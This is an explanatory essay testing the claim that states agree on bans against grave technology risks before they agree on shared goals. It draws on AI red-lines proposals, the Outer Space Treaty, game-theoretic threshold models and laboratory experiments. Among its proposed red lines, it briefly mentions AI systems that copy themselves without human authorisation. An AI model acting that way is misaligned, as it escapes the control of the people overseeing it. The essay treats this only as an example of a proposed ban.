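# Risk restrictions and shared goals in international technology agreements: which come first, and why

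## The claim and how to test it

Governments make two broad kinds of commitment in agreements about powerful technologies, and many treaties contain both. Restrictions, such as a ban on biological weapons, are duties not to do something, or to keep it below a limit, in order to prevent harm. Affirmative goals are aims to bring about something good, such as wider access to a technology, its development in poorer countries, or shared standards that let equipment from one country work in another. The ordering claim is that states agree on restrictions against grave risks before they agree on affirmative goals. Its current proponents apply it mostly to artificial intelligence (AI), but they defend it with examples from weapons control, aviation, public health and the environment, so it can be tested against the history of those fields.

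### The claim as advice and as history

The best-known recent wording comes from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French Center for AI Safety. At the launch of the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign on 22 September 2025, Segerie told reporters that even if governments were still divided over what they wanted to use AI for, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do" (Hayden Field and Elissa Welle, *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*, The Verge, 2025).

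This advice about what governments should settle first depends on a belief about what they can settle. In its list of questions and answers, the Global Call campaign describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It reasons that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross their borders. A red line here is a specific use or behaviour of a technology that states prohibit in all circumstances. The campaign's examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation. It endorses none of them, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

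That choice affects how much the signatures prove. In the launch press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations as signatories, and those totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories agree that some prohibitions should exist, which is weaker than supporting any particular one. They sign as individuals and organisations, so their names do not bind any government. The campaign asked states for an agreement by the end of 2026. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

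*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a companion article on the AI policy site of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, takes this advice further. It argues that red lines "lay the groundwork for broader international cooperation", including compatible standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. The article separates bans on uses, such as mass surveillance by police, which bind the people who deploy a system, from bans on behaviours, such as giving any help with biological weapons, which bind its designers. Under a behaviour ban, a company would have to prove in advance that its system complies, and the article concedes that the makers of many current language models probably could not do this. States might agree quickly on such a ban and then find that nobody can show who is complying.

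*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) presents the ordering claim as history. The article, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished from Forbes in July 2026, says that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. They start with "narrow, practical risk reduction" and build outwards. It says civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance "all followed that path", but gives no treaty or date for any of them.

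The article draws on *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. The four dangers it finds recurring in the policies of very different governments are AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. It proposes a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which would leave national laws in place and add common definitions, minimum safeguards and joint responses. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested at the launch that countries could agree to treat a model as high-risk once its training takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and could keep a shared register of dangerous incidents, according to ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the event. Thomas Greminger, the GCSP's director, argued in *Launch of the report on global compact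 on extreme AI risks* (2026) that shared perceptions of a threat "may be sufficient to enable international cooperation, even among strategic rivals".

The report's evidence is mainly about national policy. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) lists first the finding that governments are already adopting similar safeguards at home. Similar national laws are not an international agreement, and the article that GCSP republished describes the legal instruments as often incompatible. That article also says that aviation, nuclear power and public health adopted rapid incident reporting without waiting for treaties. If that is right, practice inside those industries came before international law, but this does not show whether the first international law consisted of restrictions or of goals.

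One form of the claim can be true while the other is false. Governments may have started with restrictions because the early ones didn't require them to give anything up, in which case negotiators who copy that order will get restrictions that also demand nothing. Or goals may have come first in most fields, while AI differs in some way that makes restrictions easier. A historical test is therefore relevant to the advice but can't settle whether it is right.

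### Treaties, declarations and their dates

A treaty is a binding agreement that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. Its title matters little, since governments also use names such as convention, charter and protocol, all of which appear in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. A non-binding declaration is a joint statement of principle or intent that creates no legal duty.

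A treaty passes through several stages, often years apart. DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the act by which negotiators fix the treaty's form and content. States then sign it. Where a treaty requires ratification, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signing does not yet bind the state. It signals a willingness to continue and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the state's formal consent to be bound, which many governments can give only after their parliament approves. The treaty then enters into force, becoming law for the states that have ratified it, usually once a set number have done so.

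A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later treaties, called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, applies this design to AI. The proposed protocol would prohibit AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until developers can put sufficient safety measures in place. A core group of countries could adopt the protocol before the rest.

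A framework convention is in some tension with the ordering claim because it sets out general aims first and detailed limits second. Yet *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which argues for starting with prohibitions, suggests such a convention as one possible way to establish them.

### Rules for coding an agreement

A reader who wants to can classify almost any agreement as a restriction or a goal, so the rules for classifying agreements have to be set before looking at the cases.

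We classify each provision separately, whatever the treaty's title. A provision is a restriction if it bars states from doing something, or requires them to stay below a limit, in order to prevent harm. A restriction is relevant to the claim about which comes first only if the harm is grave, meaning large-scale loss of life, major war, or damage that states could not easily undo. A provision is an affirmative goal if it commits states to bring about a benefit. Inspections, reports and liability rules can serve either purpose, so they count as neither. By this rule a register of AI incidents is also neither, although the Strategic Foresight Group would call it risk reduction.

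Technical standards need a separate classification rule. A standard counts as an affirmative goal when its purpose is to make a system work across borders, and as a restriction when it sets a limit to prevent harm. The classification of much of the aviation precedent depends on this rule, since a common standard for aircraft can both make international flight possible and prevent crashes.

The test does not count preambles, because diplomats open nearly every text with a hope for humanity, and counting those hopes would make nearly every agreement appear to have an affirmative goal. For example, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a non-binding text that nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, begins by reaffirming an interest in AI that is "useful, and widely available to all", but its three main commitments concern model evaluation, accountability,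 and early warning of incidents.

An agreement counts as a tie if its working provisions contain both a restriction and an affirmative goal. A package deal, in which some states accept restrictions in return for benefits, is also a tie, because neither half would exist without the other. A framework convention and its protocols count as separate agreements, each with its own date.

The test dates each treaty by the adoption of its text, or by its opening for signature if the treaty is usually known by that year. It does not use entry into force, which also depends on ratification. The Outer Space Treaty needed five ratifications, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and entered into force within nine months of signature, while the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 and took more than four years. The Global Call's list of precedents mixes the two kinds of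 date. It gives the year of entry into force for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970), the Biological Weapons Convention (1975) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997), which opened for signature in 1968, 1972 and 1993. It gives the year of adoption for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) and the Mine Ban Treaty (1997). Mixing the dates introduces errors of two to four years, which can reverse a finding about what came first.

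A tally of agreements should record breadth and depth separately. Breadth is the number of states that support an agreement. Depth is how far the agreement requires them to depart from what they would have done without it. The Global Call cites both a non-binding UNESCO recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, which all 193 member states adopted, and the Mine Ban Treaty, which obliges its members to destroy their stockpiles but which the largest military powers have not joined. Giving each of these restrictions one point hides the possibility that states accept restrictions early only when the restrictions require little of them.

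### The Outer Space Treaty, article by article

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which has seventeen articles, is a good test of these rules because people classify it differently. Arms control specialists group it with the nuclear treaties, while space lawyers treat it as the founding document for a new field of activity.

| Article | What states agreed | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| I | To explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, with free access and freedom of scientific research | Affirmative goal |
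| II | Not to claim sovereignty over space, the Moon or other celestial bodies | Restriction, but not against a grave risk |
| III | To follow international law, including the UN Charter | Neither; the law already applied |
| IV | Not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies; no military bases, weapons tests or manoeuvres on celestial bodies | Restriction against a grave risk |
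| V | To help astronauts in distress and warn others of dangers to them | Affirmative goal |
| VI–VIII | To take responsibility for national activities, including those of companies; to pay for damage; to keep jurisdiction over registered craft | Neither |
| IX | To cooperate and respect the interests of others; to avoid harmful contamination | Both |
| X–XIII | To consider requests to observe flights, share information, open lunar stations to visitors, and apply the treaty to joint ventures | Neither |
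| XIV–XVII | Signature, ratification, amendment, withdrawal and languages | Neither |

A count of articles gives two restrictions, two affirmative goals and one article with both. If only grave risks count, Article IV is nearly the only restriction, against two goals. Readers who classify the treaty by its title or opening article will call it an agreement on goals, while those who classify it by what most worried Washington and Moscow will call it a restriction. Under the rule for mixed agreements it is a tie, because states accepted Articles I and IV on the same day.

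Depth again complicates the comparison. Article IV prohibits placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, it does not prohibit launching nuclear-armed ballistic missiles through space. Both superpowers already had such missiles and kept them, so the ban ruled out a possible new deployment without restricting existing nuclear forces. Article I is not obviously deeper, since it promises that exploration will benefit all countries but does not specify what any country must share.

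### Choosing the starting date

The treaty had predecessors, and a historian can get the order they want by choosing which one to start from. Discussions about keeping space peaceful began before the first satellite flew in 1957. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* recounts that the United Nations returned to the subject of nuclear weapons in space after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that in October 1963 the General Assembly passed resolution 1884, which urged states not to deploy them there. On 13 December 1963, the Assembly adopted a broader Declaration of Legal Principles, which UNOOSA, the UN's space office, still publishes alongside the treaty. Its first principle was that states should explore space for the benefit of all mankind. A history that starts in October 1963 therefore has a restriction first and an affirmative goal second, as the ordering claim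 predicts.

The order reverses if the history starts two years earlier. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 1721, which declared space free for all states to explore and called for cooperation on weather research and satellite communications. In the same resolution, the Assembly told states not to claim territory in space, but it did not ban weapons there.

The answer changes again if only binding agreements count. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in outer space, in the atmosphere and under water. If that treaty counts as a space agreement, a binding restriction came more than three years before any binding goal. The two tie in 1967 if it is classed under nuclear weapons instead.

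The remedy is to start with the earliest joint text that the main rival powers supported, and to order declarations and treaties separately. For space, an affirmative goal then comes first among the declarations. Among the treaties, either a restriction comes first or the two tie, depending on how the test ban is classified. Space is a single case with three possible answers, so it is weak evidence for a general law. The ordering claim needs cases that give the same order under more than one reasonable rule.

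### Counting only the successes

The Global Call lists existing agreements to show that red lines are possible, including the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, the Mine Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. The list shows that rivals can agree on restrictions, but it cannot show that restrictions are easier to agree on than goals, because it leaves out agreements on goals and negotiations that failed.

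Suppose governments attempt ten restrictions and four affirmative goals, and succeed with five of the restrictions and three of the goals. A list of successes would contain more restrictions than goals, even though the success rate was 50 per cent for restrictions and 75 per cent for goals. Counting only successes also distorts timing. If talks on a ban begin early, drag on and collapse, while talks on a shared standard begin later and succeed, a record of signed texts will show only the standard.

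Some of the successes are also partly failures. The campaign's list includes the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, a non-binding text that the General Assembly adopted by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, after an attempt to negotiate a binding convention had failed. The declaration is a genuine example of a restriction, but it is also at least partly evidence that states do not readily agree on restrictions.

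In space, both shared goals and risk restrictions have failed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set the goal of sharing the benefits of lunar resources equitably, but none of the United States, Russia and China has ratified it. That fits the ordering claim, since a specific affirmative goal failed where the ban in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty had succeeded. But states have also never adopted the much broader ban that Russia and China proposed in 2008, on placing any weapons in outer space.

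## Incentives to avoid a shared disaster

The Global Call campaign appeals to a shared interest in avoiding disasters. This interest does not guarantee restraint, because a state can want to avoid a disaster and still prefer to leave the work to others. Restraint depends largely on whether a state gains or loses by breaking an agreement that the others keep. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes that condition precise.

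### The prisoners' dilemma and the coordination game

In a prisoners' dilemma, each state gains by defecting whatever the others do, though all would be better off if all cooperated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, illustrates this with a nuclear arms race between two states. Building the weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1. A state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, neither can take anything, and each still loses 1. The table lists State A's payoff first.

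| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 2 by holding back. A therefore builds either way, and so does B. Both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Promises alone don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its own. The states need a way to detect and penalize breaches.

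In a coordination game, each state wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. The usual example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose half a stag is worth 3 and a rabbit 1.

| | B hunts the stag | B hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts the stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A hunts rabbits** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

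Here A's best choice depends on B's. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing course alone. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both hunt rabbits. They prefer the stag, but each will hunt rabbits if they doubt the other will hunt the stag. An agreement can work without penalties because it gives each hunter a reason to expect the other to hunt the stag.

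### Common interests and common aversions

In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) used a related division, between dilemmas of common interests and dilemmas of common aversions, to explain why self-interested states accept international rules. The main example of the first kind is the prisoners' dilemma, in which states that follow their own interest reach an outcome that all of them like less than another they could have had. To escape it they must collaborate, which for Stein means setting up ways to monitor cheating and ensure compliance.

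In a dilemma of common aversions, states all want to avoid some outcome but disagree about which alternative is best. They only need to coordinate on a rule, which is then self-enforcing because no state gains by breaking it. For example, two drivers at a crossroads obey the traffic lights because, although each would rather go first, both want to avoid a crash.

In Stein's theory, "common aversions" describes a pattern of payoffs, not the severity of the outcome. Two broadcasters who want the same radio frequency have a common aversion to interference, even though the worst that can happen is noise. An arms race that could end in nuclear war may instead be a dilemma of common interests, because each side still gains by arming. The theory therefore does not imply that agreements against catastrophes enforce themselves; if it did, the ordering claim would nearly follow.

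Even a common aversion to disaster may not produce stable restraint. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. Stein points out that they can avoid the crash by agreeing which of them will swerve, or by both swerving. But if both promise to swerve, each can gain by driving straight on, so mutual restraint needs assurances against cheating, as it does in a prisoners' dilemma.

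The economist Scott Barrett's 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* makes a distinction closer to the one in the ordering claim. It has one chapter on mutual restraint, or agreeing what states ought not to do, and another on coordination and global standards, or agreeing what they ought to do. Classing coordination with what states ought to do is awkward for the ordering claim.

In a 2016 paper, *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett argued that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but coordinate fairly easily. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out the paper's models. In a 2016 talk, Barrett called the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination".

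The eradication of smallpox is one of the paper's two success stories. In the paper's model, a country that eliminates the disease while others do not ends up worse off than if it had not tried. If every country eliminates it, each saves lives and can stop using a costly and risky vaccine, and these gains outweigh the effort. This makes eradication a stag hunt. Because eradication requires states to act, it is closer to an affirmative goal than to a restriction, so coordination can support goals as well as prohibitions.

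### When restraint enforces itself

A catastrophe can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game if states know the threshold beyond which it occurs. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed this for a general model. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used a version in which every unit of restraint costs the same, which makes the derivation short.

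Suppose there are N states. One unit of restraint, such as a tonne of emissions avoided, costs the state that supplies it c and gives every state a benefit b. If c is larger than b but smaller than Nb, the states face a prisoners' dilemma, because no state gains by supplying a unit on its own but all of them gain when all supply it. Suppose there is also a threshold of Q units, and every state loses X unless total restraint reaches it.

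Suppose that all the other states supply equal shares of Q/N. If the remaining state does the same, its payoff is bQ − cQ/N. If it supplies nothing, the total falls short and its payoff is b(Q − Q/N) − X. Equal shares are stable when doing its part pays the state more, which reduces to:

X > (c − b)Q/N

The right-hand side is what a state gains by not supplying its share of restraint. Supplying half a share would be worse than supplying none, because the state would give up some of that gain and still suffer the catastrophe.

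With ten states, c = 10, b = 2, Q = 50 and X = 100, each state's share is 5 units. Shirking saves a state (10 − 2) × 5 = 40, well below the 100 it would lose. The table shows one state's payoff with and without the threshold.

| One state's choice | No threshold: others do their shares | No threshold: others do nothing | Threshold: others do their shares | Threshold: others do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
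| **Supplies 5 units** | 50 | −40 | 50 | −140 |
| **Supplies nothing** | 90 | 0 | −10 | −100 |

With the threshold, the state does best by matching the others, whereas without it the state would do better to supply nothing whatever they did. This satisfies even Stein's strict definition of a self-enforcing rule, under which a defector's loss must be immediate and come from the defection itself, not from retaliation.

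As the last column shows, if nobody else acts, one state's 5 units cost it money and prevent nothing, so mutual inaction is also an equilibrium. To avert the catastrophe alone, a state would have to supply all 50 units at a net cost of 400, four times what the catastrophe would cost it. Fear of the disaster therefore gives a state reason to act only if it expects the others to act too. Barrett describes creating that expectation as a task "for which treaties are exquisitely suited".

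Treaties achieve less when there is no threshold for disaster. In the treaty game from Barrett's 2016 paper, states first choose whether to join, and the members then act only if they gain as a group. Suppose there are ten states, and each unit of action costs the state that takes it 10 and gives every state a benefit of 2 (c = 10, b = 2). Five members would only break even, so the treaty takes effect with six. If one of the six left, the remaining five would have no reason to continue, so all six stay. The other four states do better by staying outside, where they get the benefits without contributing.

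Uncertainty about the threshold can undo the coordination game. Suppose that states know only that it lies somewhere in a range of width R, with every point equally likely. To be safe, they must supply enough restraint to reach the top of the range. A state that then cuts back by one unit saves c − b and raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/R, at an expected cost to itself of X/R. Once the range is wider than a single state's share, restraint at the top is stable only if:

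X/R ≥ c − b

In the example, c − b is 8. If the threshold lies between 45 and 55 units, R is 10 and X/R is 10, which is above 8, so restraint holds. If it lies between 25 and 75, R is 50 and X/R is 2, which is below 8, so every state cuts back on restraint. The outcome changes at R = 12.5. In the wide range, each additional unit of restraint would be worth 40 to the ten states together and cost 10 to supply, but the state supplying it would get back only 4, so the ten are in a prisoners' dilemma again.

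Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be weakens restraint much less than uncertainty about where the danger begins. In these models, a state that thinks the loss is equally likely to be 50 or 150 behaves as if the loss were certain to be 100. Governments can therefore disagree about the severity of a danger and still restrain themselves, as long as they agree closely enough on where it begins.

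### Experiments with thresholds

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested a catastrophe game with a known threshold, which Barrett describes in detail. Groups of six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it did not, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. If everyone paid €2 every round, each player kept €20, whereas if nobody paid, each could expect an average of €4. Even so, only five of the ten groups reached the target.

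Barrett blames the rule against communication. If the players could have signed a treaty, anyone who left it would have ended up worse off. The other five would have contributed only €84 between them, knowing that the defector would rather pay the missing €36 than risk losing everything. The defector would then have kept €4 instead of €20.

In a 2012 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Players first communicated through nonbinding proposals for a group target and nonbinding pledges of their own contributions. Each could then buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and each member lost €15 if the group fell short of the threshold. When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, a player who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save €5.25 but lose €15 because the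 group would fall short.

Eight of the ten groups that knew both the threshold and the loss avoided catastrophe. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than promised. All ten groups avoided catastrophe when the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine groups had no chance of avoiding catastrophe and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance.

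The players who faced the uncertain threshold also promised more than those who knew the threshold, but contributed less. On average, they proposed a group target of 166 chips, compared with 152 among players who knew the threshold, but their groups contributed only 77. About 82 per cent gave less than they had pledged. A strong joint declaration about a catastrophe can therefore be accompanied by very little restraint.

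*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a later experiment that varied the width of the range. With the payoffs used, the theoretical dividing line was 15.8 chips.

| Threshold, in chips | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe, out of ten | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
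| 145–155 | 10 | 4 for certain; 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | None for certain; 1 with a 7% chance | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, which lie on either side of the predicted line. The paper reports 500 participants, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same sessions, which leaves the three rows between them as the new evidence.

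If uncertainty prevents cooperation, a scientific warning that narrows it might restore cooperation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 40 groups of six in a ten-round game. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe on average, compared with 42 per cent for groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. The other groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference, as the chance was 38 per cent. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with ten groups in each condition that improvement was not statistically significant.

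Most groups that received the precise warning aimed for the expected threshold of $120, which left an even chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that about $2 more from each player would have made them safe, but only a fifth of the groups contributed that much. Uncertainty still did less damage than in the single-round experiments, where a wide range of possible thresholds had left groups with almost no chance of avoiding disaster.

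A larger online experiment found that groups can fail to avoid a catastrophe even when they know the threshold, if reaching it is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, describes how 750 people played in groups of five, with 40 tokens each. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, which took half of their money, but only 64 per cent reached a known threshold of 150, which took three-quarters. Contributing to the higher target was still an equilibrium, but the reward for trusting the others to do the same was small. An equal share left a player with 10 tokens, against 4 for a player who contributed nothing and let the catastrophe happen.

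When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28 per cent of groups contributed 150 tokens. Some groups also received a mid-game warning that the danger was closer than they had thought. Of the groups given a vague warning, 28 per cent reached 150 tokens, compared with 36 per cent of those given a precise one. Neither result was a significant improvement.

### From laboratory groups to states

These experiments are good evidence about cause and effect because the experimenters changed the threshold while holding most other things constant, and contributions changed largely as the theory predicted. Players did not need to care about the climate to respond this way, since Barrett and Dannenberg never told the players in their 2012 game that the climate had motivated it.

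The experiments can't show how much uncertainty real governments will tolerate. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that matching tokens and endowments to the costs that countries face is extremely difficult, and they urge caution in applying the numbers. Milinski is more confident, and in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* concedes that real conferences are much more complex but maintains that the game represents the basic interaction correctly.

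Governments answer to voters and parliaments, vary widely in wealth, and may not know each other's costs, all of which should make coordination harder for them than for the players. But unlike the players, they can negotiate for years, build inspection systems and punish defectors through trade, which should make it easier. Perhaps the largest difference is that a government may value a lead over a competitor for its own sake, while a student gained nothing when another player lost.

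These experiments show when people act together to prevent a loss. They do not show whether the same people would have agreed as readily to pursue an equally large gain, and players never had to choose between a restriction and an affirmative goal.

### Restraint on frontier AI

In November 2026, Martin and Kelly applied game theory to the rivalry between the United States and China over frontier AI, the most capable systems. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), published by the law and policy site Just Security, argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Their follow-up, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of these systems in ways that auditors can verify.

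The argument holds only if each country prefers restraint when the other is holding back. It is not enough that both would do better under mutual restraint, because that is also true in a prisoners' dilemma. Analysts disagree about whether countries have this preference. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, starts from a one-round prisoners' dilemma in which mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) instead treats the competition as a stag hunt, in which the reward for cooperating is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes and partly the gains from trade.

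The two models give different results because their payoffs differ. Suppose a state gains G by racing ahead while its rival holds back, loses X in a catastrophe, and raises the chance of a catastrophe by p if it races. Holding back is the better choice only if pX is larger than G. If the gain from a lead is 10 and the loss in a catastrophe is 1,000, holding back is better only if racing adds more than one percentage point to the risk.

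Both governments would have to believe this about their own laboratories. A government that trusts its own developers and fears only the other side's will estimate p as close to zero and race, even if it greatly fears a catastrophe. The US and China may already be in this position, since according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem.

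The condition also assumes that the rival is holding back. If the rival is racing, a state that stops gives up its position and may suffer the catastrophe anyway. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore makes restraint depend on each side's confidence that the other is also constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Verification of the kind Martin and Kelly propose would supply some of that confidence, which might be enough in a stag hunt. In a prisoners' dilemma, a state would still gain from a breach that inspectors detected unless a penalty followed.

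Nobody knows which training run or capability would cause a catastrophe, so the threshold results count against a general agreement to hold back. Governments could use a negotiated figure, such as Sundeep Waslekar's suggested cut-off for high-risk models, to decide which models to inspect, but they still would not know whether one more model just above the cut-off would bring disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg make the same point about climate negotiators, who wanted a threshold based on science because a political one would not be credible.

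A large enough loss could outweigh this uncertainty, because X/R can exceed c − b even when the range is wide. Barrett observes that if the loss were unlimited, every country should want to act whatever the others did, and coordination would be unnecessary. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has behaved as though it believed AI could cause an unlimited loss.

Governments can also change the payoffs deliberately. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal to pace AI development that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Trade agreements might also change the payoffs. According to Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, linking cooperation on trade to a shared benefit creates,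 at best, a coordination game. Even with a well-designed link, then, each side would still need to expect the other to comply.

Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if each government thinks that its own racing adds substantially to the danger and can see that the other has stopped. These conditions are more plausible for a few dangerous practices than for frontier development as a whole.

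### Which agreements coordination favours

Parties are most likely to keep a restriction without outside enforcement when they give up little by complying and would expose themselves to serious harm by breaking it. If the harm has a threshold, scientists must also be able to locate it precisely. A ban on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, one of the Global Call's examples, meets these conditions fairly well, because a state that broke it would raise its own risk of an accidental war in return for a military advantage that its commanders might not want. A cap on the capability of AI models meets them poorly, because companies would have to give up valuable products to stay below a threshold that nobody can locate.

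Restrictions this easy to keep may change very little. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a restraint on AI that the two governments announced at a leaders' meeting. Each already favoured it for its own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. The announcement may still have reassured both sides, but it had almost no depth.

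Countries can agree on common standards just as easily, and they can keep to them without the threat of a catastrophe. When a standard becomes more useful as more countries adopt it, each country wants to use what the others are using, and a country that departs from the standard loses the benefit at once. Countries may argue about which standard to choose, but once they have chosen, few have a reason to cheat. Stein adds that some standards, perhaps including the common calendar, involve no dilemma because everyone's interests already agree.

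Technology standards can also make a restriction work where countries would otherwise face a prisoners' dilemma. MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, used such standards to limit the oil that tankers release into the sea. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute its success to the fact that each country gained more from adopting the standards as more countries did so. The treaty's success did not depend on a known threshold or a fear of sudden disaster.

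If ease of coordination determines what states agree on first, the early agreements in any field should include standards and shared projects as well as prohibitions, and prohibitions that require states to give up a lot should come late or fail. The claim that restrictions come before shared goals would then be right only in fields where most available restrictions require little sacrifice and most available goals are hard to coordinate.

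## Agreeing on prohibitions while disagreeing about aims

The payoff models explain when states will keep a rule, but they explain little about how governments that want different things from a technology agree on a rule. A prohibition might be easier to agree on than a goal because states may reject the same outcomes for different reasons, a prohibition may leave fewer gains to divide, its wording may be clearer, and people may feel losses more strongly than gains.

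### Shared worst outcomes

People often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) argues that courts depend on this. When judges disagree about a general principle, they turn to something more specific, agree on the result, and give only as much theory as the case needs. For example, two judges might reject the same punishment, one because it is cruel and the other because it deters nobody.

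John Rawls described a similar pattern in *Political Liberalism* (1993). In what he called an "overlapping consensus", citizens with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that either side would abandon if the balance of power shifted in its favour, and gave a treaty between rival states as a typical example. By that standard, a ban that rivals accept for self-interested reasons is a modus vivendi, even if they have several such reasons.

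Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear" is closer to the ordering claim because it begins with what people want to avoid. As Kaufmann explains in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, Shklar started from a worst evil, cruelty and the fear it inspires, "which all of us know and would avoid if only we could", rather than from a highest good. Ashenden and Hess, in an essay on the history site Bunk, find this approach especially useful where conflicts over values are intractable.

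A small example shows how the reasoning could apply to states. Three governments rank five possible futures for a new technology.

| Rank | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private market | National programmes | Joint programme |
| 2 | National programmes | Joint programme | Private market |
| 3 | Joint programme | Private market | National programmes |
| 4 | Arms race | Mass-casualty accident | Arms race |
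| 5 | Mass-casualty accident | Arms race | Mass-casualty accident |

No goal can win a stable majority, because two of the three would always prefer a different one. A and C prefer a private market to national programmes, A and B prefer national programmes to a joint one, and B and C prefer a joint programme to a private market. But all three would vote to rule out an arms race and a mass-casualty accident, even though they disagree about which is worse.

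This last feature partly answers a difficulty that Shklar raised in *Putting Cruelty First*. Most people may agree about right and wrong, Shklar wrote, but they differ enormously in how they rank the vices. For someone who believes that all sin begins with the rejection of God, pride is worse than cruelty. The three states can live with such a difference unless preventing one disaster makes the other more likely, as when sharing safety research reduces accidents but helps a rival build weapons.

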